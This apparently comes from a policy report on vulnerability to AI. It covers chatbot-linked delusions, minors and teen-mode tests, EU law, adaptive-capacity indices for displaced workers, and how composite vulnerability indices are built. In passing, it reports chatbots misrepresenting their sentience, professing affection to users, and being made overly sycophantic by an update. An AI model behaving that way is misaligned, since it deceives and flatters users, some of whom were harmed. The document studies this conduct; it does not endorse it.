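Many affected people never reach a hospital. *Delusions and Harms Associated With AI Chatbot Use* (Morrin, Soundararajan and colleagues, 2026) analysed 185 reports that people had sent to a support group, roughly half about themselves and half about a relative, partner or friend. Clinicians found descriptions of delusions in 102. About 32% of the reports mentioned an earlier mental illness, and in 45% the raters suspected that a new one had begun.

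The reports mentioned an earlier psychiatric diagnosis for 55% of the people who wrote about themselves, but for only 9% of the people described by others. The second figure may be low because the form for relatives and friends did not ask about diagnoses, so the reports do not show that most of those harmed had been healthy. The raters also agreed poorly on whether an illness was new. Morrin and colleagues warn that the reports, which came from people who wanted to report harm, cannot show how common such harm is or whether chatbots cause it.

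Chat logs have a similar limitation. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) examined conversations submitted by users who had suffered psychological harm. In every user's logs, chatbots misrepresented their sentience or abilities and professed romantic or close platonic affection. These findings describe the hazard, but to learn about sensitivity, researchers would also need logs from people who received the same declarations and were not harmed.

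Another difficulty is that contact can change sensitivity. In *It Is the Journey, Not the Destination* (2026), Morrin, Au Yeung and colleagues describe users who drift towards delusion or suicidal crisis over days or weeks, sometimes after they have begun to sleep badly and withdraw from other people. Someone who talks to a chatbot until four every morning may be much easier to harm by the second week than on the first night, when a sign-up questionnaire would have recorded them as low risk.

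### Minors

Chatbots may well harm minors more easily than adults, as many people assume, but the evidence is thin. *A scoping review on the mental health harms of LLM-based chatbots* (Diel, Torous and colleagues, 2026) found 119 relevant articles. Of the 32 that discussed harms in general terms, only one raised the effect on children's social and emotional development. Just 13 of Morrin and colleagues' 185 reports concerned someone under 18, but we can't infer much from that without knowing how many minors use chatbots and how likely they are to contact a support group.

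OpenAI launched a teen mode for ChatGPT in August 2026, with extra restrictions and alerts to parents. The Youth AI Safety Institute tried more than 4,000 prompts before and after the launch, and its *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment* rated ChatGPT an "unacceptable risk" for anyone under 18. Its testers discussed suicidal thoughts, self-harm and disordered eating on more than a dozen new accounts linked to a parent's, and the parents received no alerts. According to *OpenAI首份青少年报告* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, OpenAI replied that linking accounts can take hours and that most of the tests had probably ended before the alerts were active. The testers answered that some accounts had been linked for long enough.

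These tests matter to parents, but they measure the hazard and its safeguards rather than sensitivity. The testers used test accounts, so they did not measure effects on real teenagers. A study of sensitivity would compare how teenagers and adults are affected by similar conversations.

### Sensitivity as a list in law

Article 5(1)(b) of the EU's AI Act, which has applied since February 2025, bans AI systems that exploit a person's vulnerabilities "due to their age, disability or a specific social or economic situation". The ban covers a system only if it materially distorts someone's behaviour, or is meant to, in a way that causes or is reasonably likely to cause significant harm. The developer need not have intended the distortion.

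The article treats sensitivity partly as a relation, because it requires both a person with a weakness and a system that exploits it, but the weakness must come from the list. The ban would clearly cover a chatbot that pressured a 13-year-old into sending money. It less clearly protects a 35-year-old in the third week of a first manic episode, since lawyers usually understand disability as a long-term impairment. In its 2025 guidelines on the ban, the European Commission excluded loneliness because anyone may experience it, yet companionship was the most common reason for using a chatbot in Morrin and colleagues' reports. Article 5(1)(a), which bans seriously harmful manipulation whoever the victim is, might still protect a lonely adult, but only if the system uses subliminal, manipulative or deceptive techniques.

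Florencia Luna, a philosopher who works on the ethics of medical research, objected to lists like this in her own field, where research ethics committees used to class whole populations as vulnerable. She proposed thinking of vulnerability as layers, which a person can acquire or lose one at a time. *Identifying and evaluating layers of vulnerability* (Luna, 2019) describes the layers as dispositions, each with a "stimulus condition" that brings it out, much as a glass is always fragile but breaks only when dropped. Some layers cascade, meaning they produce or worsen others.

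A man who lives alone, has slept badly for a week and trusts a chatbot more than his friends has three layers of vulnerability. They might not harm him until the developer releases a more flattering version. He then stays up later to talk to it and stops answering the phone, so the layers cascade, with one making the others worse. Someone could help by removing one layer, for instance by getting him to sleep, without deciding whether he belongs to a vulnerable group. The harms in Morrin and colleagues' reports clustered around an onset in the middle of 2025, soon after OpenAI acknowledged that an update had made GPT-4o too sycophantic. This timing offers a little support for the layered account, although growing use could also explain it.

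The hospital study suggests, with qualifications, that AI creates sensitive groups that the usual categories miss. In 18 of its 28 cases, the chatbot seemed to amplify existing symptoms, and in only three did it seem to set off psychosis in a previously healthy person. So these were mostly people who were becoming ill, which is not a new kind of sensitivity, but many had no diagnosis of psychosis yet and would not have appeared on a list of people with psychotic disorders. Attachment to an AI is a better candidate for something new, because nobody could have had it before there were AIs to talk to.

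AI may also make lists less useful by finding each person's weaknesses individually. Several articles in Diel and colleagues' review warn that chatbots could manipulate users through negative thoughts they had shared earlier. A system that learned that a customer spends recklessly after arguing with his brother could exploit this without data on his age or income.

### The trouble with labels, and with doing without them

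The historian Greg Bankoff made a broader criticism of the word "vulnerable" in *Rendering the World Unsafe* (2001), arguing that it belongs to a long Western habit of describing much of the world as dangerous. In the colonial period, Europeans saw the tropics as full of disease and in need of Western medicine. After the Second World War, the same regions were described as "underdeveloped" and in need of aid, and later as "vulnerable" to disasters and in need of Western expertise.

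Faas (2016), in *Disaster vulnerability in anthropological perspective*, reports the complaint that the concept of vulnerability makes people affected by disasters look passive and powerless. Von Meding and Chmutina (2023), in *From Labelling Weakness to Liberatory Praxis*, also criticise its use as a label for weakness. Such a label leaves out what people already do well, such as knowing which neighbour's cart to move first when their street floods.

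Labeling people as vulnerable can also hurt them. According to *Shared decision making in mental health*, treating everyone with a mental illness as vulnerable hides the differences between them and can lead to stigma and overprotection. When researchers exclude these patients from studies for their own safety, doctors know less about how to treat them. Research on chatbots has a similar gap. *Use of Generic Large Language Model Chatbots for Mental Health Issues* notes that estimates of how many psychiatric patients use them for mental health are largely absent.

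Marino and Faas (2020), in *Is Vulnerability an Outdated Concept?*, found that some anthropologists who work between disaster agencies and local communities had moved away from the idea of vulnerable populations and toward treating vulnerability as a dispute over what counts as a risk and what a good future would be. People in crisis might well dispute a developer's idea of the risk. *Seeking Late Night Life Lines* (2025) describes chatbots as de facto crisis support within a strained mental health system, where human help also has barriers. If a chatbot ends the conversation whenever someone mentions suicide, the developer has less to worry about, but the user may have nobody else to talk to late at night.

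Still, a fund has to decide who qualifies, and a regulator has to be able to tell a company what it did wrong. *Investigating assumptions of vulnerability*, which favours Luna's layers, accepts that the concept must be of practical use in protecting people. In *Mythopolitics of “community”*, Faas and Marino defended "community", another flawed category, partly because they worried that attacking the term would signal hostility to people who use it to win scarce resources. Attacking "vulnerability" could likewise signal hostility to a flood-prone town that had finally got onto a list of vulnerable places.

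Supporters and critics of an age-based rule can both be right. Suppose a chatbot has 1,000 users, of whom 100 are minors, and 10 of the minors and 30 of the adults are highly sensitive to it. Minors are then three times as likely as adults to be highly sensitive (10% against 3.3%), which is a good reason to protect them as a group. But an age-based rule would restrict 90 minors who don't need the protection and miss 30 of the 40 highly sensitive users.

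A developer could reach some of those 30 by watching for circumstances instead, such as a user who has not slept or who says that the chatbot is the only one who understands. Luna recommends something close to this, and the developer could keep age limits as well. But the company would have to examine people's most private conversations for signs of weakness, and the same information would be very useful to anyone who wanted to exploit them. An age limit requires only one fact about each user, though the company may have to guess it. Torney and Radesky explain in *What we still need to know about the new ChatGPT for Teens* that ChatGPT's teen mode starts automatically when the user is known or suspected to be a teenager.

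## Adaptive capacity: who could recover or adjust

Suppose an insurance firm replaces two secretaries with an AI system. One is 34, has eight months' pay saved and lives in a large city. The other is 59, has credit card debt and lives in a town where the firm was the main employer of office staff. Their jobs were equally exposed, and they lose the same wage. A year later, the first may well have another job, while the second may have stopped looking. Climate researchers would attribute much of this difference to adaptive capacity, the part of vulnerability that concerns what people can do about a harm.

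### Coping, adapting and transforming

Some researchers add a *transformative capacity* to the capacities to cope with a shock and to adapt before the next one. This is the ability to change a system fundamentally when adjusting it is no longer enough. The Stockholm Resilience Centre's *Resilience requires balancing the capacities to cope, adapt, and transform* gives a family's emergency savings as an example of coping, switching to drought-resistant crops as adapting, and ending dependence on fossil fuels as transforming.

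A secretary who lives on savings for six months is coping, and one who retrains as a nursing assistant is adapting. No secretary can bring about transformation alone, but a country could, for example by making people's incomes depend less on having a job.

Coping can give people time to adapt, but the Centre warns that adaptation without transformation can keep a harmful system going. Retraining schemes might do this. A government that moved displaced clerks into another office job exposed to AI every three years would adapt each time without deciding what to do if office work ran out. Climate policy has a similar bias towards small changes. O'Neill, van Aalst and colleagues found in *Key Risks across Sectors and Regions*, a chapter of the IPCC's 2022 report, that most recorded responses to climate change were minor modifications of existing practices, with little evidence of transformation.

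### General and specific capacity

Some kinds of adaptive capacity help against almost any hazard. In 2007 the IPCC listed education, income and health as generic capacities, and contrasted them with institutions, knowledge and technology that help against one hazard, such as drought. A family can use its savings after a flood, an illness or losing a job, but an irrigation pump doesn't help in a flood.

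General capacity may not turn into specific capacity by itself, though governments often hope it will. *The limits of poverty reduction in support of climate change adaptation* (Nelson, Lemos and colleagues, 2016) examines this in Ceará, a dry state in north-east Brazil. The researchers surveyed about 480 farming households in 1998 and a similar number in 2012, both drought years. Between the surveys, the federal government began paying poor families an allowance if their children went to school and were vaccinated. Average income per person more than doubled after inflation, and the share of adults with a high school education rose from 4% to 15%. Yet the share of households that had to eat less, eat worse or rely on help for food also rose, from 22% to 35%.

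Nelson and colleagues suggest that families spent little of the extra money on protection against drought. Access to irrigation rose only from 17% to 24%, although irrigation greatly reduced a household's risk of going short in 2012. The state had also phased out its emergency food baskets and work schemes, leaving households to manage much of the risk themselves.

The comparison is weaker than it looks, because the 2012 drought was far worse. On the study's rainfall index, zero is a normal season and −2 an extreme drought. All six surveyed districts scored close to normal for February to April 1998, between −0.7 and 0.6. In 2012, five of the six scored −1.5 or lower. Higher incomes may therefore have prevented something worse, and wealthier households were less likely to go short of food. The study better supports the narrower conclusion that more money did not automatically lead to more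 irrigation. Similarly, a hospital with a growing budget is no safer from AI-assisted attacks if it spends the money on medical scanners rather than backups.

### Capacity that nobody used

Norway has high general adaptive capacity, but *Questioning Complacency* (O'Brien, Eriksen and colleagues, 2006) concluded that the high national level hid barriers to adaptation, particularly for the people most vulnerable to climate change. The IPCC cited other Norwegian research, which found that weak incentives to prepare for floods had offset the country's high capacity. It also noted that the United States had suffered terribly from Hurricane Katrina even though most researchers rated its capacity highly, and blamed a failure of adaptive infrastructure.

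The summer heat of 2003 caused more than 70,000 excess deaths in Europe, according to *Heat-related mortality in Europe during the summer of 2022*. France had the doctors, money and weather forecasts to protect people, and the IPCC described the necessary measures as relatively inexpensive. But according to *A predictive model relating daily fluctuations in summer temperatures and mortality rates*, France did not treat summer heat as a major cause of death before 2003 and had only limited warning systems.

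The French health ministry drew up a national heat plan in 2004, and another heatwave followed two years later. *Quantification of the heat wave effect on mortality in nine French cities* reports that a model based on earlier summers predicted 6,452 excess deaths for July 2006, whereas about 2,100 occurred. *Quantifying the contributions of climate change and adaptation to mortality* estimates that the death toll of August 2003 would have been about 74% lower, at roughly 3,900, if France had already had the lower sensitivity to heat it showed in later years.

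France cannot have become much richer or better educated between 2003 and 2006. It already had most of the capacity, but seems to have started using it only after some 15,000 people died in the 2003 heat wave. These estimates don't separate the effect of the official plan from that of greater public awareness. Heat also remains a problem across Europe, which had about 61,700 heat-related deaths in the summer of 2022.

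A country or a group of workers can therefore have a high capacity score even if nobody acts. A late response to a wave of job losses or false accusations of fraud can at least protect people who would otherwise be harmed later, but after a loss of control of AI, there might be no opportunity to correct the mistake.

### Soft and hard limits

People who adapt can still run out of options. The IPCC's *Glossary* for its 2022 report defines an *adaptation limit* as the point at which adaptive action can no longer protect what someone values from intolerable risk. The limit is soft if options may exist but are not currently available, and hard if no action would help.

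According to O'Neill and colleagues, small-scale farmers and many coastal households have already reached soft limits, mainly because of finance, governance and policy. They expect coastal communities that rely on natural protection, such as reefs, to reach hard limits from 1.5°C of warming. A grant can pay to raise a house but can't revive a reef in water too warm for coral. Soft limits may also become hard if nobody removes the obstacles in time.

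Most limits on how displaced workers can adapt look soft. The 59-year-old secretary might retrain if someone covered her living costs and an employer would hire a 60-year-old trainee. The government could also replace her wage, but not the company of her colleagues. A complete loss of control over an AI system would be a hard limit, because by definition nobody could correct the system.

The speed of AI progress may create a limit that is more difficult to classify, because it is hard for workers but soft for whoever decides how fast to deploy AI. If retraining takes two years and AI can do the new job after 18 months, a bigger training budget won't help, but slower deployment would.

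### An index for 356 occupations

Manning and Aguirre tried to measure how well American workers could get through a job loss. Their index has four components and covers 356 occupations, which account for 95.9% of the US workforce. The last column of the table gives some of the evidence they cite for each component.

| Component | Measure | Evidence that it matters |
|---|---|---|
| Liquid wealth | Median wealth without homes, businesses and vehicles, minus unsecured debt | Liquid savings provided half of the self-insurance of Danish households after a job loss |
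| Skill transferability | Similarity of the occupation's skills and activities to those of other occupations | Ten percentage points more transferability went with 1–4% smaller earnings losses |
| Local job density | Total jobs per square mile in the areas where the occupation's workers are | In Sweden, displaced workers in sparsely populated areas lost substantially more earnings |
| Age | Share of workers aged 55 or over, which lowers the score | Americans aged 55 to 64 were 16 percentage points less likely to find new work than those aged 35 to 44 |

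Density here means jobs of every kind, so a city counts as dense for interpreters even if it has no work for interpreters.

For each component, Manning and Aguirre first pulled in extreme values and then calculated a z-score, the number of standard deviations by which an occupation lies above or below the average. They averaged the four z-scores with equal weight, reversing the sign for age:

A = (z(wealth) + z(skills) + z(density) − z(share aged 55 or over)) / 4

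Finally, they turned A into a percentile rank from 0 to 1, weighting each occupation by its number of workers. A capacity of 0.75 means the average worker in the occupation is better placed than 75% of US workers.

Suppose an invented occupation is 1.0 above average on wealth, 0.2 above on skills and 0.4 below on density, and its share of older workers is 0.8 above average. Its A is (1.0 + 0.2 − 0.4 − 0.8) / 4 = 0, which is average, because savings offset age and a thin local job market. Research by Tol and Yohe, which the IPCC cited in 2007, casts doubt on such trade-offs. They found that some elements of adaptive capacity cannot replace others, so an economy is as vulnerable as its weakest link. Workers in a town with no vacancies can't find a job there however much they have saved, though their savings might pay for a move to another city.

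More exposed occupations tend to have more adaptive capacity, with a correlation of 0.502. Of the 37.1 million workers in the most exposed quarter, 26.5 million were in occupations with above-median capacity. Another 6.1 million, or 4.2% of the workforce, were in the lowest quarter for capacity. If exposure and capacity were unrelated, that group would have about 9.3 million workers (a quarter of 37.1 million).

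The 6.1 million are mostly clerical and administrative workers. About 86% of them are women, according to *Measuring US workers' capacity to adapt to AI-driven job displacement* (Manning, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026). Their share of employment is highest in college towns such as Laramie, Wyoming, and state capitals such as Springfield, Illinois, where universities and public offices employ many clerks. But the share is between 3.1% and 5.2% in 90% of metropolitan areas, so a programme limited to the worst-affected towns would miss most of these workers.

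Climate hazards often fall hardest on the people least able to recover. The IPCC's *Summary for Policymakers* of 2022 says that the most vulnerable people are disproportionately affected, and that harm in cities is concentrated among marginalised residents, for instance in informal settlements. The cheapest land is often the most dangerous, so a map of exposure gives a rough idea of who needs help. AI exposure at work, by contrast, comes largely from office tasks, which tend to be better paid. The more exposed workers therefore tend to be better able to adapt, largely because of their savings. Liquid wealth correlates with exposure at 0.59, and skill transferability at only 0.23. A government that used exposure alone might give financial analysts the same priority as office clerks, since both score 0.50.

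The contrast applies to jobs, but not to every way AI can affect people. The Dutch parents were exposed to a fraud-scoring model because they needed help with childcare costs, which is much more like living on cheap land.

### Can a web designer have no vulnerability?

To shade the points on a chart, Manning and Aguirre combined the two measures into a vulnerability score:

Score = √((1 − capacity) × exposure)

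The table applies the calculation to three occupations. The last column repeats it with each capacity multiplied by 0.8, an arbitrary adjustment that assumes even the best-placed workers would lose some capacity.

| Occupation | Workers | Exposure | Capacity | Score | Score with capacity × 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Secretaries and administrative assistants | 1.7 million | 0.59 | 0.14 | 0.71 | 0.72 |
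| Interpreters and translators | 53,000 | 0.82 | 0.29 | 0.76 | 0.79 |
| Web and digital interface designers | 111,000 | 0.68 | 1.00 | about 0 | 0.37 |

The first row leaves out legal, medical and executive secretaries. Interpreters score higher than secretaries despite having more adaptive capacity, because so much of their work is exposed. A fund that helped occupations in order of score would help 53,000 interpreters before 1.7 million secretaries.

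The score for web designers can't be right as a measure of how badly losing their jobs would hurt them. Their capacity of 1.00 means only that they rank highest among the occupations, not that they could cope with the loss. If every American's savings vanished overnight, the ranks might barely change, and web designers could still score about zero. The adjustment raises their score to 0.37 and hardly moves the other two. Nobody knows what the right adjustment would be, because the index doesn't measure what displaced web designers lose. Manning and Aguirre, however, offer the formula only "for visualization purposes".

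An occupation's average also hides large differences between the people in it. Manning and colleagues compare a 30-year-old computer network architect in San Francisco, who has worked in several industries, with a 56-year-old who has spent a whole career at one small company in a smaller market. Both score 0.99 on the index.

Papanikolaou raised broader objections when he discussed an earlier draft in September 2025. He stressed that exposure is not the same as displacement, and that an occupation can do well while some of its workers do badly. In the study of US earnings that he cites, technologies that raised demand for an occupation most hurt its older workers and those who earned more than their colleagues, perhaps because their skills were hard to use elsewhere. This is a problem for an index that treats wealth as protection, because the best-paid web designer probably has the most savings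 but may also have the most income to lose.

He also objected that the weights had little empirical basis and should reflect how much each characteristic protects people who lose their jobs. In the January 2026 version, Manning and colleagues still weight the four components equally, for simplicity and transparency, and concede that they may not matter equally. They report that the link between exposure and capacity holds under many other ways of building the index, but that the results for particular occupations depend more on the method. Papanikolaou would also have liked a version that included housing, the main form of saving for many households.

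The index's use of age is also a problem. An occupation scores higher on adaptive capacity if few of its workers are 55 or over, but the clearest warning sign so far is the fall in hiring of people aged 22 to 25. A graduate who never finds a first job has not been displaced from any of the 356 occupations, so the index does not count them.

### When many people lose their jobs at once

The index's most serious limitation is that most of the evidence behind it comes from localised job losses, such as factory closures, after which the rest of the economy carried on much as before. Manning and colleagues acknowledge this and say the index may be most informative when someone loses a job but related occupations stay stable. If AI cuts jobs across a cluster of related occupations, the number of jobs left may matter more than any characteristic of the worker.

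The formula for skill transferability illustrates the difficulty. For a given occupation, it is

T = Σ (jobs × similarity × (1 + growth)) / Σ (jobs × (1 + growth))

where the sums run over the occupations a worker might move to, and growth is the government's projection for 2024 to 2034. T is therefore an average similarity, with more weight on larger and faster-growing occupations. If each of those occupations lost half its jobs, both sums would halve and T would stay the same, although a displaced worker would find half as many jobs to apply for. T does fall if only the most similar occupations shrink, but only if the projections have foreseen it.

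A dense job market could even become a disadvantage. A designer who loses a job in San Jose normally has many other employers nearby. If those employers all dismissed designers in the same year, the designer would also face many local rivals for any vacancy. Savings would probably still help, since wealthier Americans suffered smaller falls in earnings after the recession of 2008 and 2009. But savings that would cover a six-month job search may run out if the search takes three years.

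Mass displacement could also affect people whose own work is barely exposed. Manning and Aguirre give the example of clerks who move into child care in large numbers. Child-care workers might then face lower pay and more competition for jobs, even if no AI system could do any of their tasks.

In such an economy, knowing which workers rank highest would not help much, because what happened to them would depend more on what governments and other institutions could do.

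### Adapting as a society

Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024), in *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*, make a general case for working on that kind of capacity. They compare AI policy with climate policy, which distinguishes mitigation (cutting emissions) from adaptation (reducing the harm from the climate change that still occurs). In AI, mitigation means controlling which capabilities companies develop and who can use them, while adaptation means trying to reduce the harm from a given capability that has spread to a given extent.

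They think controls at the source will become less effective as AI gets cheaper. The computing needed to train GPT-3 cost an estimated $4.6 million at least in 2020, and two years later one company offered the same performance for a tenth of that. Small teams can cheaply strip the safeguards from models they have downloaded. Controls also block good uses as well as bad ones. For example, a developer might remove knowledge of virology because a terrorist could abuse it, but a medical student needs that knowledge.

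Bernardi and colleagues describe harm as a chain that runs from development and diffusion through use and initial harm to the final impact. Society can adapt at the last three stages. *Avoidance* makes a harmful use more difficult or more costly. *Defence* reduces the initial harm if someone tries it anyway, and *remedy* limits the damage after that. These are some of their examples:

| Threat | Avoidance | Defence | Remedy |
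|---|---|---|---|
| Election manipulation | Make interference a crime | Help voters and platforms recognise fake content | Rerun the election in extreme cases |
| Cyberattacks on critical infrastructure | Cooperate across borders to catch attackers | Use AI to find and repair flaws in software | Keep backup power and rapid repair plans |
| Gradual loss of control to AI decision-makers | Restrict automation of high-stakes decisions | Require human oversight and audits | Remove harmful AI systems from their roles |

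Bernardi and colleagues offer the examples to help people think of options, and make no claim about how well any would work. In the Dutch benefits case, a better scoring model would have changed the technology, whereas a hardship clause would have been a remedy. For job displacement, the obvious remedy is money, and Bernardi and colleagues point out that compensation could even exceed the lost wages.

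The remedy for loss of control, removing the AI system from its role, is the least convincing entry because it requires somebody who still has the power to do so. If a government gradually handed decisions to AI, it could use this remedy in the early years but might no longer be able to by the time everyone agreed it was necessary. A government that feared this would have to rely mostly on avoidance and defence.

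Bernardi and colleagues call a society *resilient* if it is good at repeating a cycle of three steps: assess the risks, find and compare possible responses, then carry some out and measure the results. France completed something like this cycle between the heatwaves of 2003 and 2006. With smoking, the same process took decades after the dangers were well understood. Bernardi and colleagues expect AI to be harder because it changes fast and often contributes to harm indirectly. They recommend that companies release new systems in stages, to give everyone else more time.

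Countries may have little time to adjust. France took about a year to produce its heat plan, while AISI found that open-weight models were four to seven months behind leading closed models in its cyber tests. A country that responded to a new closed model as quickly as France responded to the heat could still be drafting its plan when a model of similar ability became available for anyone to download.

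Bernardi and colleagues mention that two US research agencies, DARPA and ARPA-H, invested in protecting infrastructure before AI that finds software flaws had become widespread. They funded a competition, the AI Cyber Challenge, for systems that find and repair such flaws automatically. In the final in August 2025, the entrants repaired most of the flaws the organisers had planted and also found some real ones. But a repair protects a hospital only after someone installs it, and a small hospital may have nobody free to do that.

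## Composite indices: how scores are built and what the choices decide

A government preparing for AI-assisted attacks may first ask how it compares with other countries, and one score per country is the easiest comparison to read. Climate researchers have built such scores for decades. They start with indicators, which are measurable quantities that stand in for something nobody can measure directly. *Design and Use of Composite Indices in Assessments of Climate Change Vulnerability* (Baptista, 2014), a guide for the US government's aid agency, gives the example of infant mortality, which can stand in for access to health care. A composite index combines several indicators into one score, as Manning and Aguirre did for American workers.

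Baptista describes eleven steps for making an index, from choosing a theory to checking the result. Two careful assessors can follow all eleven and still rank countries differently. Much of the difference comes from how they select indicators, fill gaps in the data, put the indicators on one scale, set the weights and combine the results.

### Choosing indicators and filling gaps

Assessors first have to decide what vulnerability contains, and the makers of four well-known indices decided differently.

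| Index | What it scores | Where exposure goes | What counts as vulnerability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Social Vulnerability Index | US counties | Left out | Statistical factors such as wealth and age |
| ND-GAIN | Countries | Inside vulnerability | Exposure, sensitivity and adaptive capacity in six sectors, such as food and water |
| INFORM | Countries | Separate | Social and economic weakness, and vulnerable groups; lack of coping capacity is separate |
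| WorldRiskIndex | Countries | Separate | Susceptibility, lack of coping capacity and lack of adaptive capacity |

ND-GAIN, an index from the University of Notre Dame, still uses the IPCC's pre-2012 definition of vulnerability, so a forecast that a country's groundwater will decline raises the country's vulnerability score. The same forecast would not affect the vulnerability score in the WorldRiskIndex. *Improving Climate Risk Metrics for Policy Action* (Bekaert, Fonton and colleagues, 2025), a United Nations University policy brief, found that most indices cite the IPCC but that their makers interpret its terms very differently. The number of indicators ranges from fewer than ten to more than fifty, and often depends on what data exist.

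Data are always missing for some countries. Assessors can estimate the missing value, substitute a similar figure or leave it out, and Bekaert and colleagues say that assessors rarely justify their choice. Missing data also affect AI indices. The International Monetary Fund (IMF) has scored 174 economies on their readiness to adopt AI, using four dimensions: digital infrastructure, human capital and labour policies, innovation and economic integration, and regulation and ethics. According to the IMF's methodological note, *AI Preparedness Index (AIPI)*, an economy gets no score on a dimension if less than a quarter of the data are available. Innovation and economic integration has six indicators, so a country with data for only two can be scored alongside one with data for all six.

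When the IMF introduced this rule in December 2024, nine economies lost their overall score. One was Taiwan, which makes most of the world's advanced computer chips. It had too little data on digital infrastructure, probably because most of those figures come from the UN and its agencies, which do not report on Taiwan separately.

### One scale, and weights that nobody chose

Nobody can add hospital beds to broadband subscriptions, so assessors convert each indicator to a common scale. The IMF uses the usual formula:

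score = (x − lowest) / (highest − lowest)

where x is the country's figure, and the lowest and highest figures are those of any country in the sample. The worst performer gets 0 and the best gets 1.

A single extreme value can distort this scale. One of the IMF's indicators is the number of secure internet servers per million people. Suppose the lowest figure is 10, a typical country has 5,000 and one small financial centre has 100,000. The typical country then scores 0.05, and nearly all the others score close to that. The indicator would hardly affect most countries' positions, whatever weight the assessor gave it.

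Weights can also arise by accident. The IMF takes a simple average of the indicators within each dimension, then of the four dimensions. Its note lists ten indicators under digital infrastructure and two under regulation and ethics. If each listed indicator counts equally within its dimension, one infrastructure indicator makes up 2.5% of the final score and one regulation indicator makes up 12.5%. A survey question about how well the law adapts to digital business would then count five times as much as the number of broadband subscriptions, which would count the same as fixed telephone lines.

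Some researchers use statistics to decide how to group variables. In 2003 the geographer Susan Cutter and two colleagues published the Social Vulnerability Index, which began with 42 variables for each of 3,141 US counties. Many of these variables rise and fall together. For example, counties with high incomes also tend to have expensive houses. Cutter and her colleagues used factor analysis, a method that finds groups of related variables and replaces each group with a single factor. Eleven factors, including personal wealth, age and dependence on a single industry, captured about 76% of the variation in the original 42 variables. They then added up the factors with equal weight because they saw no defensible way to choose other weights.

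Factor analysis shows which variables vary together across counties, but not which ones matter in a disaster. If no household in any county had flood insurance, insurance would not vary and so would drop out of the analysis, even if the lack of it ruined thousands of families. A factor can also explain much of the variation between counties yet have little to do with who gets hurt.

### How the average decides the ranking

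Suppose an assessor scores two countries from 0 to 1 on sensitivity, lack of coping capacity and lack of adaptive capacity, where higher is worse. Country A scores 0.9, 0.9 and 0.1. Its people are easily harmed and its emergency services are poor, but it plans well for the long term. Country B scores 0.6 on all three.

The ordinary average puts A at 0.63, slightly above B. An assessor could instead use the geometric mean, which multiplies the three scores and takes the cube root. For A this gives (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.1)^(1/3) = 0.43, well below B, so B now ranks as the more vulnerable country.

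With the geometric mean, the vulnerability score can also depend on whether the assessor measures strengths or weaknesses. If the assessor measures strengths, A has 0.1, 0.1 and 0.9, and the geometric mean is 0.21. Subtracting that from 1 to turn it back into a vulnerability score gives 0.79.

| Method | Country A | Country B |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary average | 0.63 | 0.60 |
| Geometric mean of the weaknesses | 0.43 | 0.60 |
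| Geometric mean of the strengths, subtracted from 1 | 0.79 | 0.60 |

Each method makes a different assumption about how people come to harm. The ordinary average assumes that strength in one area makes up for the same amount of weakness in another. The geometric mean of weaknesses assumes that one great strength protects a country almost by itself, while the geometric mean of strengths assumes that one great weakness can undo everything else. This last assumption is close to Tol and Yohe's finding that an economy is as vulnerable as its weakest link. It also seems the most plausible for A, since good plans for 2040 do not help anyone escape a flood today. But we cannot tell from the data which assumption is right without comparing the scores with actual harm.

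INFORM's risk score is the geometric mean of its scores for hazard and exposure, vulnerability, and lack of coping capacity. This works well for hazard, because a country exposed to no hazard is at no risk, however poor it is. ND-GAIN's overall score is (readiness − vulnerability + 1) × 50, and readiness includes the conditions for business investment, so a better business climate can cancel out a worsening water supply.

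Revising an index's method can change its rankings dramatically. In 2021 the WorldRiskIndex ranked Vanuatu, a Pacific island state, as the country with the highest disaster risk. The next year its makers introduced new indicators and formulas, and the Philippines ranked first and India second, though neither country's danger from earthquakes and storms had changed much.

Tonmoy, El-Zein and Hinkel (2014), in *Assessment of vulnerability to climate change using indicators*, reviewed a sample of published climate assessments. Most used methods from multi-attribute utility theory, a branch of decision theory about choosing between options that differ in several ways, to combine their indicators. The assessments rarely met the conditions these methods require. For a weighted sum, the value of improving one indicator must not depend on the level of the others. Doctors and roads break this condition,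 because another doctor does little for villagers who cannot reach the clinic.

Fewer than a third of the studies considered uncertainty and nonlinearity at all. An indicator is nonlinear if equal changes in it have unequal effects. A second month of savings helps a dismissed secretary far more than a twenty-fifth, but an ordinary scaled score rises equally for both. Few of the studies examined the prevailing methods critically or tried to develop new ones, although the theoretical literature had already raised the problems.

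### Shocks that hit everyone, and poor people in rich countries

Like Manning and Aguirre's capacity ranks, most of these scores measure position relative to others rather than distance from safety. Suppose that 80% of hospitals in one country could run for a week without computers, 50% in another and 20% in a third. The IMF's formula gives these countries scores of 1, 0.5 and 0. If a new AI model then helps criminals disable backup systems and the shares fall by half, to 40%, 25% and 10%, the scores do not change. They would also stay the same if every country's share fell by 20 percentage points instead.

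Scoring countries relative to each other is a minor defect if the assessor only wants to know which country is worst off, but a serious one if the question is whether any country is safe. Many worries about AI concern changes that could hit every country within the same few months. The index could stay the same while every country became much easier to attack.

Assessors can avoid the problem by fixing the ends of the scale in advance. If 0 means that no hospital could manage and 1 means that all could, the scores in the example fall to 0.4, 0.25 and 0.1, which reflects the shock. Fixed ends are easy to choose for a percentage but harder for something like the number of cybersecurity specialists, because somebody has to decide how many would be enough.

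Relative scores can also make a serious problem look moderate. *Global vulnerability hotspots* (Feldmeyer, Birkmann and colleagues, 2021) points out that Latin American countries often rank in the middle globally only because parts of Africa and South Asia are worse off. It also notes that national averages hide pockets of severe poverty in large countries, and cites a UN investigation that found extreme poverty increasing in some rich countries.

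Suppose that 54 million people in a rich country have a vulnerability score of 0.2 and the other 6 million have a score of 0.9. The national average is 0.27. A country of 5 million people who all score 0.5 looks almost twice as vulnerable, even though the rich country's highly vulnerable group is larger than the other country's entire population.

Local indices can identify the 6 million. According to Bekaert and colleagues, these indices often reveal patterns that national figures hide, but their designs differ so much that places are hard to compare. An indicator that works for districts may not work for countries. The Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research warns that indicators typically do not transfer between scales, even if the underlying causes of vulnerability are similar.

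### What vulnerability indicators can be used for

In *Indicators of vulnerability and adaptive capacity*, Hinkel (2011) argued that vulnerability indicators are unsuited to most of the purposes people have for them. He listed six purposes: setting targets for cutting emissions, identifying vulnerable people and places, raising awareness, allocating money for adaptation, monitoring adaptation policy and advancing scientific research. He concluded that indicators are suitable only for identifying vulnerable people and places, and only at a local scale, where the assessor can define the system narrowly. For the other five, he judged that either vulnerability was the wrong concept or indicators were the wrong method.

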